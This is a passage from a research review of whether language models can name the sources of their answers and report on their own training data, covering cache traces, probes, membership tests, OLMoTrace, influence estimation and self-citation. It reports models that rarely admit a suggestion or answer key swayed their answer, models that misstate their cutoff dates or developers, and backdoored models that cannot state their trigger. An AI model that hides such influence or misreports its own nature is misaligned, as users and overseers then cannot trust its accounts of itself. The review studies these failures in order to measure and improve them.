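The researchers then paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cached state of the question and answer from one run to the other. Every eligible report changed to match the run that the state came from. For example, when the document was about snow and the answer was "Paris", the model now reported "context", although the document didn't mention France. The model's judging the answer against its own knowledge can't explain these changes, because the answer and the model's weights were the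 same in both runs. With longer passages from Wikipedia, 97.2% to 100% of reports changed.

In the two smaller models, the team also found a direction in the cached values that controlled the report. Moving the values along this direction changed at least 98.9% of reports, while random changes of the same size affected at most 1.1%. Applying the same change while the model was answering made it switch between the document and its memory in 51% to 85% of runs, contrary to the instructions in the prompt, compared with up to 24% for random changes. The trace therefore seems related to how the model chooses its source.

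The researchers do not claim that source reports are generally accurate or that models can introspect freely. They kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report, so the 100% figure measures how reports changed, not how often they were right. They also leave open whether the trace records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it.

In the first row of the table, the expected report is "context". But the team had checked that each model could answer without an informative document, so the model would have said "Paris" anyway. If a source must make a difference to the answer, that report is wrong.

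A trace in the cache also doesn't guarantee an accurate report. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models on word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. The models always recognized their own words when asked immediately. When asked after a whole block of pairs, with no feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. Their average accuracy across both kinds was 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the models were mostly biased towards crediting the user.

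### Do models admit when a suggestion changed their answer?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured whether supplied information affected a model's answer by removing it. In their main test, a user asks a question and suggests an answer. The model replies and adds a line naming any information it relied on, or "none". The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion.

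The suggestion counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the prompt included it, but at most once in four attempts without it. It counts as non-influential if the model rejected it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four attempts without it. Cases with two matches are excluded. This test resembles the one for training documents, but it requires editing the prompt instead of retraining the model.

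Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model names an influential suggestion and how often it leaves out a non-influential one. A model that always names the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it mattered | Named it when it didn't | Balanced accuracy |
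|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion at most 31% of the time. These low rates may partly reflect what models have learned to mention, not only what they can detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential suggestions, but when the developer's instructions contained an answer key, it named the key in 92% of the cases where the key influenced its answer and never when it didn't.

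### Training on counterfactual labels

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to make better statements. They took each model's own responses and replaced only the final line, naming the information if the removal test showed that it had mattered and writing "none" if not. No human had to write the labels, because they came from the model's own answers with and without the information. Training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI.

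| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 |

These figures are for user suggestions on a test of 105 questions. On the larger set used for the frontier models, the three Qwen-based models scored 0.79 to 0.81 after training. The labels were essential, since Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 when the researchers shuffled them among the examples. Teaching Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its written reasoning didn't help users, because it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer.

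The task is easier than the headline scores suggest. A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model rarely gives a wrong suggested answer by coincidence. The cases where the answer matches are a better test, since the rule can score only 0.50 on them. On these cases, the three Qwen-based models scored 0.49 to 0.68 before training and 0.74 to 0.82 after, so they had clearly learned to do more than check whether the answer matched the suggestion.

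The models may have learned to judge which questions they could have answered without the suggestion. If a question is obscure, for example, the suggestion probably mattered, and a model could infer this without any record of how it answered. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Their method beat asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer, but a fairer comparison would train a second model on the same labels and have it judge from the text alone.

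The skill also carried over only partly to other kinds of source. Qwen3-8B became better at acknowledging a user's claim of expertise, which it had not seen in training, but hardly better at acknowledging notes in the developer's instructions (0.62 before training, 0.63 after). Training it on user suggestions alone lowered its score on search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to either name a suggestion as its source or name no source.

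### Why the same training would be costly for pretraining documents

Each of these labels takes four extra answers, which a model can write in minutes. Zhou and colleagues' whole project used about 650 GPU-hours. To label a pretraining document the same way, a developer would have to remove it and retrain the model. One training run of the larger Olmo 3 model took up to 1.2 million processor-hours.

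One run could produce labels for thousands of unrelated facts. But most of the labels would be "non-influential", since many facts appear in several documents, so the model would have few positive examples to learn from.

Checking the result would take even more compute. Zhou and colleagues measured influence again after training, because training can change how readily a model adopts suggestions. Doing the same for pretraining documents would require another round of retraining. The method is therefore practical only for small models and planted facts, at least until there is a way to measure influence accurately with less compute.

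### Reading the source from a model's activations

Researchers can also train a probe on the model's internal activity instead of relying on what the model says. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built examples from Wikipedia passages in which a model had only one possible source for a name. If the model could supply the name without the passage, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to remember it. Otherwise, they left the name in, and the model had to read it.

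Their probes told the two cases apart with a score (macro-F1) of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contained some of the information needed to tell the cases apart, but not most of it. In a harder test, the correct answer appeared in an unrelated passage, so a model could identify it as correct only from memory. A linear probe still scored 0.724, but a more complex one fell to 0.541, apparently because it had learned to detect repeated names.

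When the model knew the answer and the passage also stated it, the probe labelled 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models prefer the passage to their own knowledge. That may be true, but a probe can indicate which source was active without showing that the model needed it. Removing the passage would usually have left the answer unchanged, as with the document about Paris.

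A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information either. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) presented false claims to models either as certain or as unverified rumour, and this wording changed how often the models accepted them. On questions about colours, swapping one component of the models' activity between the two versions reproduced 30% to 68% of this effect. In a test with facts about countries and states, a direction in the model's activity learned on one set of facts distinguished certainty from rumour almost perfectly on the other. Yet changing the activity along that direction in any single layer shifted the model's choices by at most 0.04, while changing the wording shifted them by at least 0.45. Edits to single layers tend to have small effects, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model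 relies on whatever a probe can read.

Methods that don't use probes usually delete parts of the prompt and measure how the answer changes. They fail when the model already knows the answer. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three that were new. They adapted four such methods to identify which passages the model had already learned from. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods weren't designed to sort passages this way, and fine-tuning only approximates pretraining. Even so, a low score can't show whether a passage was irrelevant or the model didn't need it because it already knew the contents.

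Abbas and colleagues got better results by comparing the probability the model assigned to a disputed word with and without the passages. This distinguished answers drawn from memory from those drawn from the passages with an average AUC of 0.79. But the comparison mostly detects what the model has memorized. A model that has memorized a date assigns it a high probability without the passages, even if it copied the date from one of them.

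Models more easily notice when a passage conflicts with what they remember. When Abbas and colleagues replaced dates in the passages with false ones, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date in about a quarter of cases but also stated the date it remembered and said the passage seemed wrong. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters never did this.

### Could a trace of one training document survive?

The cache holds only the current conversation. After a model trains on a document, the software discards the keys and values, leaving only a small change to the weights. To name the document later, the model would have to identify it from that change.

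Models do retain some information about their training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues taught a model to identify which of two training stages a name came from. They also trained it on six groups of names in sequence, and probes could then distinguish names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. But when the researchers mixed all the groups from the start, the probes did no better than chance. Developers normally shuffle documents within a stage of pretraining, so this kind of trace would at best distinguish one stage from another.

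A training stage is also far less specific than a document. Choosing between two stages takes one yes-or-no decision. If Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, choosing one of the 5.9 billion documents would take about 32 such decisions.

The larger obstacle is that different documents change the same weights. Suppose the sailor's blog and the keeper's obituary both give 1874 as the date for Marrick Point, and each raises a certain weight by 0.3. The total increase is 0.6, but it would be the same if the blog had added 0.5 and the obituary 0.1, so the final weight doesn't show how much each document contributed.

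Documents also have their own wording, which can leave a more distinctive trace in a model. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a single exposure made a document's text slightly more probable, and most of the effect survived later training. But this is a trace of the text, so to cite the document for a fact, the model would also need a link from the fact to that text. Even that link would not show whether the model had learned the fact from that document or another.

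Source-aware training teaches a model to link a fact to a document that states it, and the BioCite results with random numbers show that weights can store this link. But the model learns the link as it learns any other association, and the link doesn't record how much the document contributed to the model's knowledge. This makes no difference when only one document states the fact. If forty documents state it, the model may learn forty links, and the weights probably don't contain the information needed to pick the document that contributed most.

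## Can a model say what its training data contains?

A user may only want to know whether a model's training data included a certain book or when the data ends, not which document taught the model a fact. Models readily answer such questions, but they can do so without any memory of training. When asked for its cut-off date, a model often repeats its developer's date or gives one that is too early. Testing what a model can do with a text is a better way to find out whether it has seen the text than asking it.

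### Where an answer could come from

Suppose a user asks, "Were you trained on *A Room of One's Own*?" A model could draw on at least five things:

- The text itself. If the model can recite passages, it could infer that it trained on them.
- Public writing about language models. This mostly concerns earlier models, because articles about a new model usually appear after its training data ends.
- Later training about its identity, in which the developer supplies answers about the model's name, maker and cut-off date.
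- The system prompt, which is text that the developer places before each conversation.
- A guess. The book is famous, so a large collection of web text probably contains it.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence. The statement must be about the model that makes it, and it must depend on the thing it reports. The paper applies these conditions to claims about consciousness, but they also suit claims about training data. If a model takes its cut-off date from the system prompt, its answer depends on the training data only through the developer, and the model would repeat the wrong year if the developer typed it.

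### "Were you trained on this text?"

Few studies have tested the plain yes-or-no question against a known corpus. The closest results are in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), where Shi, Xiang and colleagues used the OLMo 2 models because their training data is public. They collected texts from the training data and similar texts from outside it, matching the two groups by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The matching worked, since a classifier that saw only the words of each text did no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

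Two of the tested methods prompt the model. Golchin and Surdeanu devised both to detect benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into training data. One names a dataset and asks the model to complete an example from it. The other shows the model an example among reworded copies and asks which is the original. Each method had an average AUC of 0.49. Simply asking the model whether a text was in its training data is unlikely to work better, because the two methods at least make the model produce or recognize exact wording.

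The best method of any kind scored 0.68. It compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how much ordinary software can compress that text, so it needs access to the model's probabilities and doesn't use the model's statements about itself.

A model's denial can be wrong too. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and interest rates. In one version, the model only chose a value from a short list. In another, it also had to say whether it knew the value or was guessing.

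GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts but chose the correct value for 76%, excluding figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's. Even on facts it said it didn't know, it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the correct figure, $55.51.

These denials carry some information. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know, and a model that can pick a price from four options may be unable to recall it without them. But the claims depend on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5 to predict each value as if it were a date before the event, its rate of claiming prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed. Two small Qwen models instead overstated their knowledge, claiming to know about 70% of the facts while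 getting only 36% to 37% right.

### "Which datasets were you trained on?"

Pretraining text rarely names the dataset it belongs to, so a model can usually say what it was trained on only from what people have written about its training data, which may be very little. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, note that Google describes Gemini's training data only as web documents, books and code.

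Even an accurate list of datasets can mislead. The developers of RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, excluded every page from Wikipedia's site. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports that the corpus still contains copies of Wikipedia articles taken from other websites. A model trained on RefinedWeb could accurately state that the corpus's developers excluded Wikipedia, even though the model had learned from Wikipedia's text.

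### "When does your data end?"

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models for their cut-off dates and separately tested each model with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, looking for dates after which the answers became clearly worse. Some models had more than one such date.

| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's date | Answers get worse after |
|---|---|---|---|
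| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 3 | October 2023 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Developers had published a date for 23 of the models. Six of the models' answers matched the published month, and the other 17 were too early, at least nine of them by a year or more.

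One likely reason is that people keep writing about each month for years afterwards, so a training corpus contains little about its own last few months. Another is that the corpus contains text about older models. For example, many web pages mention September 2021, the cut-off date of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date from such pages, or from text that older models wrote. If so, its answer fails Šekrst's first condition, because the date belongs to a different model.

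A correct cutoff date also doesn't show that a model has examined its own knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly the cutoff date stated by its developer, Meta, although its answers about the news got worse for events months before that date. On the financial facts, Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to chance for values after mid-2021, but it still responded that it knew values up to early 2023. The simplest explanation for the exact date is that Meta supplied it in later training or in the prompt.

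A model's knowledge can end well before its training data does. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They measured how well each model predicted every version, without asking the models any questions. The date of the version a model predicts best is its effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

Models trained on the Pile best predicted Wikipedia versions from around March 2020, the date of the copy in the corpus. The RedPajama model had trained on a copy from March 2023, but it best predicted versions from around mid-2019. Old web pages caused this mismatch. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the model's training data were versions from before 2023, many of them duplicates that the developers' filters had missed.

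A model may not have a single effective date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined how up to date small OLMo 2 models were on 18 recurring facts and found that their answers did not point clearly to one year.

The training cutoff dates that developers publish can also be too early. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on monthly financial news and recorded when each model's accuracy settled at a lower level. This was June 2026 for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That month matches the date Haiku's developer gives, but it is four months after Sol's official date, though the estimate for Sol could be off by up to three months. If Sol gave its official date, it would probably understate how recent its knowledge is.

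A model can have two correct cutoff dates. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to February 2025 and that its training data ends in July 2025.

### "Who made you?"

Some models name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models at some point named another organization as their developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts meant to unsettle a model's identity, models that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) also lists models that described another model's abilities as their own or referred users to another product's documentation.

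When a model gives the wrong name for itself, the name may be a clue to its training data. The model may have been trained on answers from another company's chatbot, either because its developer used them as training examples or because users had posted them online. The training data may also have included many articles about that better-known product. The name alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

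Šekrst traced where language models' descriptions of themselves come from. She used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers published versions saved during training. She counted phrases in four training corpora and compared them with about 90,000 texts the models wrote. The standard statement that an AI is not conscious was almost absent from the pretraining data but common in the example conversations used for instruction tuning. Those conversations contained about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining.

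The models' self-descriptions were also inconsistent. When Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the models mostly stopped describing themselves as they had learned to. An instruction-tuned model described a typical human day when asked for its own diary. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may describe themselves more consistently. But consistency wouldn't make the statements true, since developers can train a model to repeat a false statement as reliably as a true one.

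### Can the model restore surprising words?

Ravichander and colleagues test a model's memory of a text without asking about its training. They hide one word at a time and ask the model to fill it in, choosing words that are hard to guess from the rest of the passage. A word's surprisal measures this difficulty:

surprisal = −log P(word | the rest of the passage).

Suppose the last word is hidden in the passage "The keeper polished the great lens with a torn petticoat." Most people would guess "cloth", so a model that answers "petticoat" was probably trained on the sentence. The researchers estimated each word's surprisal, or how unexpected it is in context, with BERT, a small, older model that is unlikely to have memorized much. One version of the test instead uses the word's rank, which is the number of words to which BERT assigns a higher probability. A passage counts as memorized if the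 model being tested restores at least two of the hidden words.

The test covered 8,000 passages, about half from popular books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' cut-off dates. With words chosen by rank, it flagged 64% of the popular passages for GPT-4, and 83% of the passages it flagged came from popular books. The usual alternative is to give the model the start of a passage and compare its continuation with the original. That method also flagged 64% of the popular passages, but only 57% of the passages it flagged came from popular books.

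A positive result on the word test is better evidence than a model's yes because it is much less likely when the text wasn't in the training data. Suppose a model says yes to 95% of the famous books it trained on and 90% of those it didn't. If a book has a 50% chance of having been in the data, a yes raises that chance to only 51%. The word test flagged 64% of the popular passages and about 13% of the new ones, so a positive result raises the same 50% chance to 83%.

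Even so, a positive result is far from proof. If only 100 of 1,000 passages were in the training data, the test would flag about 64 of those 100 and 120 of the other 900, so only 35% of its flags would be correct.

The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers had to assume that GPT-4 had trained on the popular books. Some words are easier to guess in famous books than in new ones, because a model can learn details such as a character's name from reviews.

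A similar approach tests whether a model has learned about a person. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, used OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model with a public training corpus. They gave it a name and 20 related names, asked who the person was, and repeated the question with the related names in different orders. Similar answers suggest the model has learned about the person. The best version of the test was right 93% of the time.

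However, the people missing from the training data were invented. The researchers had joined halves of two real names and taken the related names from unrelated Wikipedia pages. These mismatched names alone could make the model's answers inconsistent, so the method may do worse on real people the model has never read about.

### Why failing the test proves little

In 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and listed 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly memorized, citing near-exact copies that GPT-4 had produced. By May 2024, GPT-4 no longer reproduced the articles exactly, which Ravichander and colleagues attribute to further training or to filters on its output.

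They tried the word test on these articles and on 100 CNN articles from after the model's cut-off date. The most precise version of the test, which left out words that other small models could guess, flagged 14 of the *Times* articles and six of the CNN ones. If the newspaper is right that GPT-4 had memorized all 100 of its articles, the test missed 86 of them.

A model can train on a text and remember too little of it to pass any such test. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared two open model families that had trained on the same 747 book sentences different numbers of times. The family that had trained on a sentence more times predicted it only very slightly better, with a correlation of magnitude 0.07 to 0.08.

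How much training text a model repeats also depends on the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models against their full training data. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the longest run of text shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, it averaged 13 to 18.

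Training on a collection of documents is easier to detect than training on a single document. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs of documents would be enough to detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test requires similar documents that the model never saw and a closely matched model for comparison, and outsiders seldom have either.

A successful extraction is also evidence only about the text tested. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does not infer from a model's ability to reproduce parts of a book that it trained on the whole book, since widely quoted passages may come from other sources. Liu and colleagues showed that a model trained on near-duplicates of a passage can learn to complete it, even if the training data never contained the passage in full.

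### Knowing a habit without knowing the documents

Models can sometimes report true things about their training that they were never told. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of risky economic choices that never described them as risky. The model then described itself as bold and inclined to take risks. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure.

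The training examples contained no self-descriptions, so copying can't easily explain this result. It is therefore an exception to the pattern Šekrst found. It also meets her second condition better than a memorized cut-off date does, because the model's statement changed when its behaviour changed.

But describing a habit is easier than naming a document. Thousands of examples push the model towards risky choices, and the same tendency can influence how it describes itself without it remembering any one example. The habit also doesn't reveal which examples the developer used, because many different sets could have produced it.

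In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not state the trigger, even though it had appeared in their training examples.

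## How does self-citation compare with tracing a source from outside the model?

Models' descriptions of their own training are unreliable, so a developer may prefer to compare an answer with the training data directly. Software can now search trillions of tokens for matching text in seconds, but a match doesn't prove that the document supports or caused the answer. Methods that try to estimate which documents caused an answer are slower and less certain. Self-citation adds almost no computation to each answer, but it is much less accurate than a good search.

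| Method | What it can show | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-citation | A document the model links to the claim | A model trained on labelled documents | Extra training |
| Search before or after answering | A document that supports the claim | Any collection of documents | A search and a longer input for every question |
| Exact-match tracing | Training documents that share the answer's wording | The full training data | A very large index |
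| Influence estimation | An estimate of which training examples affected the answer | The weights and the training data | Heavy computation for every training example |
| Trained source ranker | Documents that probably support the answer | A collection, and answers with known sources | Training the ranker |
| Prototype model | Training passages linked to parts of the model that produced a word | A model with this design | Training a new model |

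### Matching an answer against the whole corpus

OLMoTrace finds passages that an answer shares word for word with a model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a version for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It has five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that also occur in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence or line.
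2. Keep the rarest ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole question and answer.

To make the first step fast, the team built an index of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows each position, much like a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats the process on the other half. Searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 checks.

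The second step multiplies the corpus frequencies of the words in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, so a short stretch of rare words can rank above a longer one of common words. For example, five words that each make up 1 in 50 words of the corpus give a product of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, while three words that each make up 1 in 100,000 give 10⁻¹⁵, so the three-word stretch ranks higher. Keeping the longest stretches instead led to less relevant documents.

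Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors, though the team used 40 terabytes of fast disks for the index. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat OLMoTrace's results as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. For example, the words "was first lit in 1874" might match a page about a different lighthouse. Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which variables and other identifiers had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a measure of how highly the true source ranked, because every changed name breaks the match.

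### Estimating influence

Influence estimation tries to find causes without retraining the model. Training on a document pushes the model's weights in a particular direction. The method compares this push with the one that would make the answer more likely:

influence(d, a) = g_a · H⁻¹ g_d.

Here g_d is the push from document d, and g_a is the push that favours answer a. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss in each direction, and its inverse accounts for some weights being easier to move than others.

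Leaving H aside, suppose a model has two weights, and moving them by (0.3, 0.1) makes the answer "1874" more likely. If the sailor's blog pushes them by (0.2, 0.1), its score is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.07, meaning it made the answer more likely. If a report on dredging pushes them by (−0.1, 0.2), its score is −0.01, meaning it made the answer slightly less likely.

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A deeper problem, according to *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), is that the theory assumes a simpler kind of training than language models receive. The estimates can disagree with the results of retraining and can change with the order of the training data.

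Tests of these methods don't always measure causes either. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. But the benchmark it uses scores methods on how well they find texts that express the fact, even though the most influential passages often don't express it.

### Training a separate source ranker

Another approach is to train a small network to recognize which document supports an answer. *DataDignity* does this with language models that have trained on 3,537 invented articles and reworded versions of them:

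1. Researchers ask a language model about the articles and record each answer with its source.
2. The ranker converts answers and documents into lists of numbers, using the language model's internal activity and the meaning of the text.
3. Training brings each answer's numbers closer to those of its source, and moves them away from those of other documents. These include near-copies that lack the fact.
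4. For a new answer, software ranks the documents by how close their numbers are.

The ranker placed a supporting document in its top ten for 52.2% of answers, averaged over nine models, compared with 37.3% for the strongest of eleven search methods. The ranker had not trained on the test articles, and most questions were disguised, for example as role-play. Even so, it missed the source for almost half of the answers, in a collection tiny compared with OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents. *DataDignity* doesn't compare the ranker with self-citation.

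### Building a model that is easier to trace

Ley and colleagues changed the model itself. Their design, PRISM, builds each prediction from a few prototypes, which are learned patterns that each resemble a cluster of contexts in the training data. The scores for the next token are

scores = W r + Σᵢ aᵢ W pᵢ.

Each pᵢ is a prototype, and aᵢ is how active it is. W converts internal numbers into a score for every possible token, and r is the part the prototypes don't explain. For instance, after "a recent report by the National Research", one prototype raises the scores of "Council" and "Institute". Software can then list training passages in which the same prototype was highly active.

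The team trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. These models' average accuracy on standard tests matched that of ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of it.

Tracing with PRISM is fast because software can store in advance which prototypes were active at each point in the training data. In a test with a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, tracing with these records was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a standard way to estimate the influence of training data. Without them, PRISM was about twice as fast as EK-FAC. The version with stored records kept roughly 80% of the training texts that the full prototype calculation ranked in the top 5%.

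Prototypes affect what the model writes. When the researchers suppressed 86 prototypes linked to sexual content, out of 16,384 in the model, the average rating for such content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2. But this doesn't show that the passages listed for a prototype taught the model anything. Ley and colleagues leave further retraining tests to future work, and they haven't yet extended the method from single tokens to whole documents, which citation would require.

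### Memory, search or both?

Huang and colleagues compared self-citation with search by varying the quality of the search results. In the table, "good search" means five documents found by a search for similar meaning. "Poor search" means that about 80% of the documents came from a weaker keyword search. The figures show the share of questions about RepliQA's invented documents that their 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

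| Method | Good search | Poor search |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Search only | 62.2% | 19.8% |
| Search, with memory as a fallback | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| Search and memory together | 59.2% | 36.1% |
| The better of memory and search each time | 70.5% | 41.8% |

Memory did better than search when search was poor, but far worse when search was good. A combined method did best in both cases, but led by only 0.3 points when search was good. Huang and colleagues found much the same pattern in their wider comparison, which also scored citations. The last row is a theoretical limit, since always choosing the better answer requires knowing which one is right.

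The fallback method uses memory only if the model judges the search results insufficient. With good search, the model rarely used memory when it should have. On the 8.3% of questions where memory was right and search was wrong, the fallback method was right 6.0% of the time, compared with 51.8% for a combined method that uses both together. But the combined method also made the model more likely to reject good search results. On the 38.6% of questions where only search was right, the combined method was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the fallback method.

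### When does training to cite pay for itself?

Huang and colleagues estimate that search makes the input about 130 times longer, because the prompt must include the retrieved documents and often some worked examples. Self-citation avoids the longer input but requires training, which took up to 320 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model.

A rough calculation shows how many questions it would take to recover the cost. The longest training run processed about 9 billion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, so the run cost as much as reading 27 billion tokens. If a typical question has 30 tokens, search adds about 3,870 more. The training would then pay for itself after

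27 billion / 3,870 ≈ 7 million questions.

That is for a corpus of 392 million tokens. The first training stage of Olmo 3 used about 15,000 times as many, so if costs grew in proportion, the developer would need about 100 billion questions to break even. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the search engine, which would favour self-citation if included. Including the cost of writing the extra training questions, or the savings from reusing computation for worked examples that appear in every prompt, would favour search.

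Self-citation could save money for a small, stable collection with many users because it uses fewer tokens. But the saving isn't worthwhile if the answers are much less accurate, and on RepliQA good search nearly doubled the share of correct answers.

### Using a self-citation as a lead

A self-citation can still be useful as a lead that someone checks by other means. Huang and colleagues asked their model how scientists could be sure that a skeleton found under a Leicester car park was King Richard III's. The model answered, among other things, that DNA had matched two living relatives, and for this it cited a document called "New Scientist Confirms Richard III Skeleton Find with 99.9994% Probability". Three checks would answer the three questions about this citation:

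| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the title in the developer's list of documents | Does the source exist? | Yes, because the model could cite only titles on the list |
| Open the document and look for the DNA match | Does it support the claim? | Yes, according to an automated check |
| Remove the document and any copies, then retrain | Did it cause the answer? | Not tested |

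Exact-match tracing could help with the third check by finding copies to remove. Influence estimation could suggest which documents to test first. It would take far less compute for ten candidates than for billions, though a shortlist from the model might leave out the real cause.

The second check can also rule out a cited document. In another answer, the model gave a broadly correct account of why online communities decline as they grow, but attributed several of its claims to "Understanding the Far-Right in Canada: A Montreal-Antifasciste Perspective". That document exists but doesn't support the claims, so the reader would need to look for another source.

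A citation can help even when the answer is wrong. In 6.2% of the RepliQA examples, the model cited the right document but answered incorrectly. A reader could correct these errors by opening the document. Checking more than one candidate also helps, because the model ranked the right title in its top ten 88.4% of the time, but first only 54.2% of the time.

These checks require access to the developer's records. A language model wrote many of the titles, so a web search for one might not find the page.

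### Documents that change or must stay private

A developer can add a document to a search index as soon as it appears and remove it just as quickly, but a model can't reliably cite a new document until it has trained on it. The model may also keep using and citing a document after its publisher withdraws it. Hohensinner and colleagues report that there is still no general way to erase unwanted data from a trained model.

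Deleting a document's title from the list of permitted citations would stop the model from naming that document, but not from using what it learned from it. The model might then cite another document for the same fact.

Self-citation can also reveal confidential information. The title of a private contract may disclose who signed it, even if the model never quotes the text. Huang and colleagues suggest studying coded identifiers and hiding parts of the output. But a code that only the developer can interpret doesn't help a reader check a claim. OLMoTrace carries a similar risk because it displays passages from the training data, which may contain copyrighted text or personal information.

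If a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't run OLMoTrace on it or retrain the model with a cited document removed. The developer could offer tracing as a service without publishing the data, but users would have to trust that the search covered all of it. With self-citation, they would have to trust that the model trained on the document it cites, but if the document is public, they could check whether it supports the claim.

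### What EU law requires developers to publish

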